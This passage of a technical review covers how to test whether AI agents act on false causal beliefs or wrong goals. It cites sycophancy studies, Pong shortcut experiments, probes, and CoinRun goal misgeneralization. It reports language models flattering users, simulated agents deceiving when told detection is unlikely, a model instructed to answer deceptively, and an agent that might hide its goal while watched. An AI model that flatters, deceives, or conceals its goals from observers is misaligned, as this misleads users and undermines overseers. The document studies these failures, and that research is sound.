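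An agent may have the wrong set of hypotheses if it keeps changing its beliefs when conditions are stable, or if it keeps a false belief despite regularly seeing contrary results.

### Flattery that survives honest feedback

Xu and colleagues' main example is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with users even when the users are wrong. Suppose honest answers win approval 80% of the time and flattering answers 60%. An agent that knew both figures would answer honestly.

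The misspecified agent has only one number, θ, for both. It assumes that flattering answers win approval with probability θ and honest ones with probability 1 − θ, as if approval of one meant disapproval of the other. No value of θ fits the truth, because 0.8 and 0.6 do not add up to 1. If π is the share of its answers that are flattering, the best fit is:

θ* = π × 0.6 + (1 − π) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.2 + 0.4π

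| Share of flattering answers | Predicted approval of flattery | Predicted approval of honesty | Best answer according to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | Honest |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Honest |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.44 | Flattering |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.40 | Flattering |

An agent keeps giving whichever kind of answer it starts with, honest or flattering. A little exploration does not help, as the row for 90% shows. One answer in ten is honest there, and honest answers win approval 80% of the time, but the agent predicts only 44% because the fit depends mostly on the other nine. An agent with a separate estimate for each kind of answer would soon learn that honest answers win approval more often.

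An agent that only flatters will keep doing so however much people approve of honest answers, because its θ* stays at 0.6. It will stop flattering every time if approval of flattery falls to 0.4, because θ* then cannot rise above 0.4. Xu and colleagues proved that this agent is certain to end up honest only if honest answers win approval more than half the time and flattering ones less than half. If both win approval less than half the time, the agent switches back and forth between honesty and flattery.

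The threshold of 0.5 comes from the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1, so other kinds of misspecification would have different thresholds or none. More generally, making the right action more rewarding than the wrong one may not be enough to correct a false model.

Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. Each model repeatedly chose between honest and flattering answers for 50 rounds and could see its ten most recent results. The researchers ran each of 100 combinations of approval rates ten times. The models were almost always honest when only honesty won approval more than half the time. When both kinds of answer won approval more than half the time, some runs stuck with flattery and others didn't. The models switched between answers most often when neither kind reached that level of approval.

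These patterns match the theory, but a greedy learner with two estimates, one for each kind of answer and both starting at 0.5, would behave similarly. It would stay with any kind of answer that won approval more than half the time and abandon any that won it less often. The experiment therefore does not distinguish a misspecified model, which has a single estimate for both kinds of answer, from a lack of exploration. A better test would make the model give enough answers of both kinds to learn how often each wins approval, and then ask it to choose.

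The second experiment was a security game. Honesty earned 10 points, successful deception earned 100 and detected deception cost 100. Deception is the better choice only if the probability of detection is below:

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45

System prompts simulated agents with different beliefs about the probability of detection. "Overconfident" agents put it between 0 and 0.1, and "pessimistic" agents put it between 0.9 and 1. The overconfident agents deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while the pessimistic agents almost never did, even when detection was impossible. A third group, with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.6, deceived less as the real risk rose but often did not stop completely.

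Suppose an overconfident agent is really detected 90% of the time, but the closest it can come to the truth is believing that the probability of detection is 0.1. It then expects deception to earn 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points on average, but it actually loses 80. The pessimistic agent resembles the dogmatic one because it never tries deception and so never learns the real risk.

The researchers did not train any of the models in these experiments. The "beliefs" were instructions and recent results in the models' context, and a model told to assume a low risk may still be able to represent a high one. The security game is therefore good evidence that a false statement in a system prompt can outweigh as many as ten contrary results in the context, but weak evidence about what training does to a network.

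A large network could easily store two approval rates, but it is unclear whether training makes it use them separately. Under policy confounding, a network can stop using a distinction it once relied on, and it would then be misspecified in practice.

### What good performance under change implies

Any of these trapped agents may still do well in familiar conditions. Richens and Everitt's theorem is about performance when conditions change, measured by regret, the amount by which an agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If an agent has zero regret under a large enough set of changes, an observer can work out the true causal model from its decisions alone. If its regret is small, the observer can work out an approximate model, which may lack weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret.

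The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision does not affect the environment, though it does affect the utility. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove this assumption.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, so that no single decision is right everywhere.
- The agent does well under every "local intervention" on every variable in the environment, including hidden ones, and under random mixtures of these interventions. A local intervention fixes or transforms a variable without regard to the others.
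- The agent knows what has changed and does not retrain.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one where a variable affects only the spread of the utility and not its average.

The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent decides each morning whether to book a technician, who costs half as much as an unattended shutdown. Booking is worthwhile if the probability of a shutdown is above 0.5. Someone then makes the machine overheat with probability q and otherwise blocks the shutdown. If overheating causes a shutdown with probability 0.9, the true probability of a shutdown is 0.9q, so an ideal agent starts booking when q passes 0.556. An observer who sees the agent switch can recover the effect of overheating by dividing 0.5 by 0.556, which gives about 0.9. Other mixtures of interventions reveal other parts of the model.

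The same example shows how little a few tests may reveal. Suppose that the agent wrongly believes that heat switches on the lamp and the lamp causes the shutdown:

| What someone sets | True chance of shutdown | Chance according to the agent | Best decision | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine hot | 0.90 | 0.68 | Book | Book |
| Machine cool | 0.05 | 0.11 | Don't book | Don't book |
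| Lamp off | 0.22 | 0.07 | Don't book | Don't book |
| Lamp on | 0.22 | 0.75 | Don't book | Book |

The agent passes three of the four tests even though its model is wrong. A developer who varied only the temperature would see perfect decisions. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that cope with a smaller set of changes have learned some causal knowledge, but less than the full model. An evaluation therefore supports conclusions only about the variables it changed, and running many tests adds little if they all change the same variable.

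A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), argues that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must encode a world model in its internal activity. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents in environments with randomness.

These results show what a robust agent must have learned, but not whether an agent will learn it in training. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not determine.

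### Whether scale is enough

Researchers disagree about whether larger models and more data will remove false causal beliefs. The case against scale starts from hidden confounders. Suppose that a second plant has the same kind of machine, lamp and shutdown, but its machine overheats on only 2% of days. A model learns from equal amounts of data from both plants, without temperatures or the names of the plants:

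| | Days with overheating | Chance of shutdown when the lamp is on | Chance of shutdown if someone switches the lamp on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plant | 20% | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Second plant | 2% | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Both together | 11% | 0.64 | 0.14 |

The model learns to predict 0.64, which is wrong at both plants. More data from the same plants would only make that figure more precise. The model also can't learn the values in the last column, because nobody in the records switched the lamp by hand. If the model then becomes an agent, its own actions will create the situations that the records lack. Further training at one plant may fix the prediction for that plant without teaching the model that the lamp is harmless.

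People who expect more from scale argue that real training data are much richer than this. A large model may recognise the plant from other details, or infer that something hidden drives both the lamp and the shutdown. Its training data also include engineers' explanations of overheating, and people too learn most of their causal knowledge from books rather than experiments. This argument is strongest for machines people have written about. In a new system, a model may guess a hidden cause correctly, but it often cannot confirm the guess from the same passive records.

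In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer a partial solution to this problem. They argue that an agent can learn how to experiment by watching, as long as it can run its own experiments later. They trained an agent to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The expert first intervened on each variable in turn, then used what it had learned to maximize a chosen variable.

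D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the tests. The agent still earned nearly the best possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. The agent had to run the experiments itself, because observing the system was not enough.

In a version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The agent learned to test only those five, even in combinations that never appeared in training. Lampinen and colleagues also found that written explanations helped agents learn the right rule from data in which the possible causes always occurred together. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, could apply experimental strategies to new cases when its prompt included examples with explanations.

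These experiments contradict the claim that passive training can teach only correlations. But the agents learned under favourable conditions. The expert's demonstrations included complete experiments on many different systems, the variables were already defined, and each episode set aside time for testing. An agent at work has to notice that its model might be wrong and decide that a test is worth running. Gogleva and colleagues' agents were free to experiment but still usually named the wrong fault.

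The argument against scale also applies less directly to current agents, many of which learn by acting as well as from stored text. Acting gives them the interventions that passive records lack, but only those their own policy selects in the environments their developers provide. Scale should therefore help most with causal relationships that people have described or that a simple test would reveal. It protects less against a false belief about one particular plant or company, especially if the agent has never had a reason to test it.

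## Testing which variable an agent treats as the cause

An agent may never meet a situation that reveals its false causal belief, so an investigator has to create such a situation. The test works like a controlled experiment in medicine.

### The intervention test

Take the cloned driver that may brake for pedestrians or for the brake light on its own dashboard. The test has five steps:

1. Name the rival causes. The list should include the intended cause, here the pedestrian, and any input that varied with it in training, such as the light.
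2. Find or build situations in which the rivals come apart. On the road, the light is nearly always on when the driver is braking for a pedestrian and off otherwise, so the investigator needs a simulator or a closed track.
3. Set one rival and hold the others fixed. The light has to stay as set for the whole trial, because otherwise the agent's own braking would switch it on.
4. Measure how much the agent's action changes.
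5. Repeat the trials until chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Suppose the investigator runs 100 trials of each combination and records how often the car brakes within a second:

| | Light on | Light off |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 96% | 14% |
| No pedestrian | 88% | 2% |

The effect of each cause is the average of two comparisons:

Effect of the light: (96 − 14) = 82 and (88 − 2) = 86, so 84 points on average

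Effect of the pedestrian: (96 − 88) = 8 and (14 − 2) = 12, so 10 points on average

The agent brakes mainly for the light. Ordinary driving would rarely show this, because almost all of it falls in the top left and bottom right cells. The rates in those two cells differ by 94 percentage points, which is the sum of the two effects, but these rates alone can't show how much each effect contributes. A safe driver with rates of 96% and 94% in the top row and 4% and 2% in the bottom row would look the same in ordinary driving.

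With 100 trials per cell, the margin of error on each effect is about 5 points, so the pedestrian probably has a small influence. With 10 trials per cell, the margin would be about 17 points, and chance could explain the pedestrian's effect. Running more trials on one agent doesn't show how others with the same training will behave. The agents that waited for the banker in different corners had all gone through the same training, so an investigator who wants to judge a training method has to test several agents trained that way.

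Skipping cells in the table can hide an effect that depends on two variables together. Suppose an agent brakes only when it sees both a pedestrian and a lit light. If the investigator starts from an empty road with the light off, adding only the pedestrian or only turning on the light will have no effect. The full table would reveal the combination, but full tables soon become impractical. Ten suspected causes with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, so with a longer list the investigator must choose which combinations to test.

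### What watching cannot settle

Déletang and colleagues developed this kind of test into a general method for studying trained agents. Their simulator can rewind a recorded run to any step, change one thing and continue with the same random numbers, so the two runs differ only in that change and its consequences. The investigator writes down the competing causal graphs, estimates their probabilities from about 1,000 runs and compares what each graph predicts.

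In their grass-and-sand maze, two of the four combinations of floor and pill position were missing from the first agent's training. The probability that it goes left when someone places the pill on the left depends on one of them:

P(left | do(pill left)) = P(left | pill left, grass) × P(grass) + P(left | pill left, sand) × P(sand)

Watching the agent in its training mazes gives only one of its two rates for going left, the 99.6% on the usual floor. Its score of 53.6% after the experimenters moved the pill works out to the average of that rate and roughly 8% on the other floor. When the experimenters set the floor instead, the agent followed it 99.6% of the time for one type and 98.7% for the other. The second agent, which had trained on all four combinations of floor and pill position, went to each side about half the time on either floor.

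In another of their experiments, two agents, one red and one blue, stand in a corridor and step left or right at the same moment. One picks its direction at random and the other usually copies it. "Blue leads" and "red leads" predict the same pairs of moves, so the probability that blue leads stays at 50% however long anyone watches. The experimenters then push the red agent to the left. If blue also goes left, the probability that blue leads falls to 36%, and if blue goes right, it rises to 82%. A single push is weak evidence, but if blue followed five pushes, the odds would be about 17 to 1 that red leads.

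Another experiment tested whether agents remembered a cue shown at the start of a corridor or used their position to keep track of it. An agent with no internal memory still reached the correct end at least 97% of the time, because it walked along one wall or the other depending on the cue. After a push to the opposite wall, its success rate fell to 10.7% for one cue and 0.4% for the other. An agent with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time.

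All these agents were tested in small grid worlds, and the experimenters already knew which rival variable to suspect. Moving the pill is a good first test because it can reveal that something other than the pill guides the agent, even if nobody has guessed what. Déletang and colleagues warn that identifying the actual variable can be much harder.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation above 99%. An agent can therefore play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

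They noticed the problem in an agent they had designed to be readable. It decided using a tree of simple rules about named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. In the example they examined, the tree chose a move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide.

Ordinary neural networks have no such tree to read, so the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a competent player. But when the researchers made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, both the readable agents and the neural networks fell to the level of random play. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025)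 shows an agent with the maximum score and a sensible-looking map that makes the right move when it can see the opponent, but moves down and misses the ball when it can't.

A second test keeps the opponent on the screen. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a set of altered Atari games, which researchers make by overwriting values in the game's memory. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents from six training methods on both versions, over 30 games each. The score is the agent's points minus the opponent's:

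| Training method | Original game | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

A score of −15 means losing 21 to 6. The IMPALA agents, which used a more complex network, showed little or no drop in score after accounting for the margin of error, so agents do not always learn the shortcut.

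According to *Does DQN really learn?* (2022), DQN perfects a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in opponent cannot return. The drop in score might therefore occur because an opponent that waits in a different place can return this shot, even if the agent tracks the ball perfectly. This can't be the whole explanation, because the invisible opponent moves exactly as usual and the same shots should still beat it. However, the network might fail against the invisible opponent because it was never trained on screens with only one paddle. The lazy opponent largely avoids this problem. Together, the two tests are strong evidence that the agents relied on the opponent's position.

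Delfosse and colleagues also trained readable agents without any information about the opponent. These agents could play whether the opponent was visible or not, so seeing it is unnecessary for playing the game. Blüml and colleagues ran a similar, larger check, asking about 130 people to play 15 games and then an altered version of each. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15, while most agents' scores fell. Without this comparison, the drop in agents' scores might only have meant that the altered games were harder.

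The pattern has since appeared in new versions of the games. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that a researcher can change a rule or a picture in a few lines of code. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games, and the agents' scores fell in most of the altered versions, including simpler ones. The agents were small networks, each trained from scratch on one game, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about large general models.

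Software that searches for causes can make the same mistake as the agents. COMET, a program by Dillies and colleagues, works out a game's rules from recordings of its memory. Its rule for Pong set the opponent's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed. The two speeds are almost always equal, and this rule is simpler than the true one, in which the opponent compares its position with the ball's. The researchers point out that changing the ball's speed directly would expose the error. Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, had already automated this kind of check in a grid world. They rewarded an agent for interventions that revealed errors in a causal model, and the resulting data produced better models than data from random play or ordinary training.

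### Altered environments and edited inputs

An investigator can change the agent's world, change only what the agent sees, map which inputs affect its output or look for information in its internal activity:

| Method | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Altered environment | How the agent behaves when a fact about its world changes | The change may affect several things at once, or make the task different |
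| Edited input | How the next action changes when only the agent's view changes | The edited view may be unlike anything the agent has seen |
| Saliency map | Which parts of the input affect the output | It does not show what the agent uses them for |
| Probe | What information the internal activity contains | The agent may not use that information |

Altering the environment gives the most direct evidence, because the agent still acts in a world with consistent rules and the investigator can watch the consequences over a whole run. The main weakness of this method is that a change can do more than the investigator intended. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call such changes "fat-hand" interventions. In the game Kangaroo, for example, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo while monkeys attack. When Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys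 and their coconuts, the PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0. But Delfosse and colleagues had found that agents in this game tend to collect points by punching monkeys. Removing the monkeys took away the agents' source of points as well as the danger, so the score of 0 does not show that they held a false belief about either.

In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change the game's objective, its difficulty or the best way to play. They advise researchers to report changes to the picture, the rules and the rewards separately. They also subtract a random player's score from each result, so that the extra points anyone could score in an easier version do not hide a drop in skill.

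Editing the agent's input often takes less work than changing its environment, because the investigator can alter a recorded image and run the network on it to get its next action without running the environment. A language model can be tested the same way by rerunning it from an edited transcript. However, an edit can produce an input that could never occur. If someone paints out the brake light but leaves its reflection on the windscreen, the agent's action might change because the light is gone or because the image is odd.

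A control edit helps separate these explanations. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of blocks, Blüml and colleagues' PPO agents scored 391. They scored 413 when the researchers coloured all the blocks red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. So an unfamiliar colour somewhere on the screen was not enough to lower the score. The agents probably failed to recognise the objects they needed to track, which is a fault of perception rather than a false belief about causes.

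As with Richens and Everitt's theorem, the results of both methods apply only to the variables that someone changed. Déletang and colleagues trained one agent to collect rewards in a room where the reward was always in the southern part. It succeeded 96.5% of the time with the reward there, but only 71% when they moved it to the west, 51% in the east and 23% in the north. An investigator who changed only the agent's starting position would have missed these drops.

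### Saliency maps

A saliency map can be made without a special environment and can reveal candidate variables that nobody had listed. Most methods blur or mask small parts of the image, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The map shows that a region affects the output but not why, and people tend to supply the reason themselves. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of them offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

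Researchers tested one popular explanation of how an agent plays Breakout. Players can score heavily by making a gap in the wall and sending the ball through it, and a saliency map highlighted the gap, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the highlight should move with the gap. The researchers shifted the blocks sideways and mirrored the scene, and the highlight did not reliably follow the gap. It seemed to depend on where on the screen the gap was.

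Their second case came from Amidar, a maze game in which the map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. The score has no influence on the game, so the researchers could change it without altering anything else. They froze it, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, usually because its character died early, so the agent was using the score in some way, perhaps to track its position along a memorised route. Yet the maps barely changed between the versions, and the changes had almost no correlation with the loss of reward.

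The Amidar map pointed to a real dependence that few people would have guessed, but it could not show how much the agent relied on the number. Nor could the Pong maps show that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore what an agent might be doing, then testing the resulting ideas with experiments.

### Probes of internal activity

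A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the type of floor, from a network's internal activity. It is useful when an investigator can record that activity but cannot easily change the environment. If a well-designed probe cannot detect the floor type, the agent is less likely to be relying on floor type, although the probe may be too weak to detect it.

A successful probe is harder to interpret. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the gap between the information a probe finds and the information a model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a network may carry information left over from earlier processing that its later steps never use. In the grass-and-sand maze, a probe might find information about both the floor and the pill in both agents, even though each agent follows only one.

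Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a probe can read from a language model's internal activity with what affects the model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements. An existing probe could read from the model's internal activity whether a statement was true. The researchers split this activity into about 16,000 components, called features. They ranked the features once by how closely each matched the probe and once by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

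They then removed equal numbers of features from different groups and counted how many answers changed:

| Features removed | Average of five repeats | Statements not used for the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The features that only the probe ranked highly still had some effect, but less than those that ranked highly for both. This gap was smaller on the new statements. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it. Probes can still be useful, but an investigator should not take a feature's weight in a probe as a measure of its influence on behaviour.

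Changing an agent's internal activity can mislead in the same way as an unrealistic image. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that more powerful edits may remove a property more completely but also damage other information, making it hard to tell which loss changed the behaviour. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore evaluates an edit both by how completely it changes the target property and by how little it changes everything else. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a control that removes the same number of directions from the activity as the original edit, but chooses them at random. This shows how much of the effect would occur whichever directions the investigator removed.

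## Telling a false belief from a wrong goal

An intervention test can show that an agent acts on the warning lamp instead of the heat, but not why. The agent may remove the bulb because it believes that a dark lamp prevents shutdowns, or because a dark lamp is its goal.

The remedy depends on why the agent tampers with the bulb. Learning that shutdowns continue in the dark should stop an agent that has the false belief, but it gives an agent that wants a dark lamp no reason to change. Better information can even make the second agent's behaviour worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of reward. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the reward model is biased, the agent will pursue the wrong goal more competently. In the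 machine room, an agent that learned more about the wiring might cut the lamp's cable, which is harder to replace than a bulb.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Collecting the coin gave the only reward, which was 10, and ended the level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

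An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent did so in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and also tested their agent with the coin made invisible. Across 1,000 episodes, the agent's average reward was nearly the same whether it could see the coin or not.

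*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the error as a wrong goal: the agent learned "go to the end of the level" instead of "collect the coin". But one could also say that the agent wants reward and falsely believes that reaching the end produces it.

Langosco and colleagues' further tests partly support the false-belief description. Their training method uses a critic, which predicts future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. On 950 images from the game, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether the coin was present made no discernible difference. The critic's prediction was therefore false in the way the false-belief description implies.

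However, the actor did not follow the critic's predictions. When the researchers let agents pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept running right in all 114 cases. The critic helps train the actor but doesn't affect its moves after training. So the agent contained a false prediction about reward, but "move right" describes its behavior better than "go where the critic predicts reward".

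### Evidence in plain view

In CoinRun, the agent gets no reward at the wall if it has missed the coin, but it has little opportunity to learn from this. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that received much clearer evidence. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. In training, it sometimes had a partner that always visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and did far worse than a random policy, even though its observations included its negative rewards.

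The agent had the information it needed and carried on, which suggests a wrong goal, but it would have behaved the same way if it could not use that information. It may never have learned to treat lost reward as evidence against a partner, because no partner in training had ever been wrong.

Their Monster Gridworld raises a similar difficulty. The agent earns 1 point for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. It usually destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, although it could see the whole grid, and collected fewer apples as a result. It may have wanted shields for their own sake, or it may have acted as if monsters could still attack.

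Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps experienced grids without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on episodes of 200 steps. Training on longer episodes would correct either a false belief about monsters or an unwanted preference for shields, so we cannot tell from its success which one the first agent had.

### Why the same behaviour fits different explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a machine might infer what people want from what they do. They split a person's policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. Any false beliefs and biases belong to the planner. They proved that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward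 function is.

Several explanations therefore fit an agent that always removes the bulb:

| What it wants | What it believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No shutdowns | A lit lamp causes shutdowns | Removes the bulb |
| A dark lamp | The lamp has no effect on shutdowns | Removes the bulb |
| Shutdowns | A lit lamp prevents shutdowns | Removes the bulb |
| Nothing | Nothing | Removes the bulb out of habit |

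It would be natural to choose the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so none can be much shorter than a description of the policy itself. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum:

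- The agent wants nothing, and its planner simply outputs the policy.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Those rewards are all negative, and the agent always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A sensible account of a person would have to describe their biases in detail, which probably makes it longer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in that account produces an opposite account of about the same length.

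More observation would not solve the problem, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the policy. The observer has to add assumptions about which goals are plausible or what counts as reasonable behaviour. People routinely make such assumptions. When participants in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) explained a simulated agent's choice of where to eat, some suggested that it wrongly believed a noodle shop was open, and others suggested that it preferred one donut store to another.

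The same problem limits what an observer can learn from Richens and Everitt's theorem, which recovers an agent's causal model from the points at which it changes its decision. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. In the technician example, the observer got a figure of 0.9 for the effect of overheating by assuming that a technician costs half as much as a shutdown. If the agent dislikes shutdowns more, and counts a technician as only 0.4 times as bad, the same behaviour implies 0.4/0.556 = 0.72.

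Training can also fail to determine an agent's goal. Friedl and colleagues proved that if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that accepts any capable agent may produce one with the wrong goal. The result does not show how often this will happen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives related limits on predicting what an agent will do in new environments, even when a world model guides its behaviour.

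### Tests that can help

If an investigator assumes that the agent acts sensibly on its beliefs, the false-belief and wrong-goal explanations make different predictions:

| Test | An agent that wants no shutdowns but blames the lamp | An agent that wants a dark lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Tell it that heat causes both | Leaves the bulb in | Removes the bulb |
| Let it see shutdowns continue in the dark | Stops removing the bulb | Keeps removing the bulb |
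| Give it a reliable way to block shutdowns | No longer needs to remove the bulb | Removes the bulb |
| Ask it to cause shutdowns on a test machine | Switches the lamp on | Removes the bulb |

The easiest test for a language model is to tell it the true cause, but the result can be ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids shown as text. The prompt explained what keys and doors did. In grids with a key but no door, where the key was useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent picked it up in 67.3% of runs, compared with about 50% expected from choosing a route at random.

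The agent may have been drawn to keys, or it may have believed that a key could turn out to be useful despite the explanation. To find out what such an agent believes, Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on its internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal were, and the agent's moves were broadly consistent with that map. If the agent uses the information the probes find, an investigator can use such a map to tell an agent that misjudges where the goal is from one that knows but heads somewhere else. But a map of positions does not show what the agent thinks a key will do.

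*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions how much such cases matter. Many of the known examples use very simple systems. In one, by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned reward only for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was placed in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. The paper argues that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. The GPT-OSS-20B results suggest that an explanation in the prompt does not fully control what an agent does. But they are weak evidence of a serious danger, because the agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of the runs with a useless key and no door.

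Letting the agent see the consequences can distinguish a false belief from a wrong goal only if the agent can learn from them. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory, so without further training they could not have learned from one unrewarded run to the wall. An investigator should first check that the agent can correct some other belief using the same kind of evidence. If it can, but still removes the bulb after seeing the consequences, a wrong goal becomes more likely.

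Some agents accept new goals as instructions, so we can measure their beliefs by varying their goals. *General agents contain world models* uses this to recover an agent's model of its environment. The agent is given a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can take one action and then make an event happen at most k times in n attempts, or take another action and then make the event happen more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome it considers more likely.

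The investigator could give the lamp agent a similar choice, this time about the next 100 days with the bulb removed. The agent presses a green button if it expects at most k shutdowns and a red one if it expects more, and it succeeds if its prediction is correct. As the investigator raises k, an agent that blames the lamp should switch from red to green at about 7, and an agent with the true model at about 22. The bulb stays out whichever button the agent presses, so a preference for a dark lamp should not affect its choice, provided that it really adopts the goal of predicting correctly.

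All these tests are less reliable if the agent has a reason to hide its goal. An agent that wants the lamp to be dark and knows someone is watching may leave the bulb alone until the test is over.

### When the question has no clear sense

The difference between a false belief and a wrong goal is clearest in a planner that stores its model of the world separately from its reward function. Even then, some errors could be either. Suppose such a planner has wrongly learned that reaching the end of the level brings reward. This error is in its reward function, but it works like a belief if the agent revises it after reaching the end and getting no reward, and like a goal if the agent never revises it.

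Many trained policies do not have separate parts for belief and desire. The CoinRun actor, for example, converts a picture of the screen into a move, and its design does not assign beliefs to one part and desires to another. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent's behaviour fits an unintended goal instead of the intended one, even though the agent is capable of pursuing the intended one. The definition does not require the agent to have an internal goal.

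Langosco and colleagues offer a formal way to tell goal misgeneralization from incompetence. They compare how well a run is explained by an agent pursuing some goal and by a "device" that reacts to its surroundings by fixed rules. In a simulated grid, a run straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a run that mostly wandered at random had a probability of 0.07. This method can't tell a wrong goal from a false belief about where the goal is, because both send the agent straight to the wrong place.

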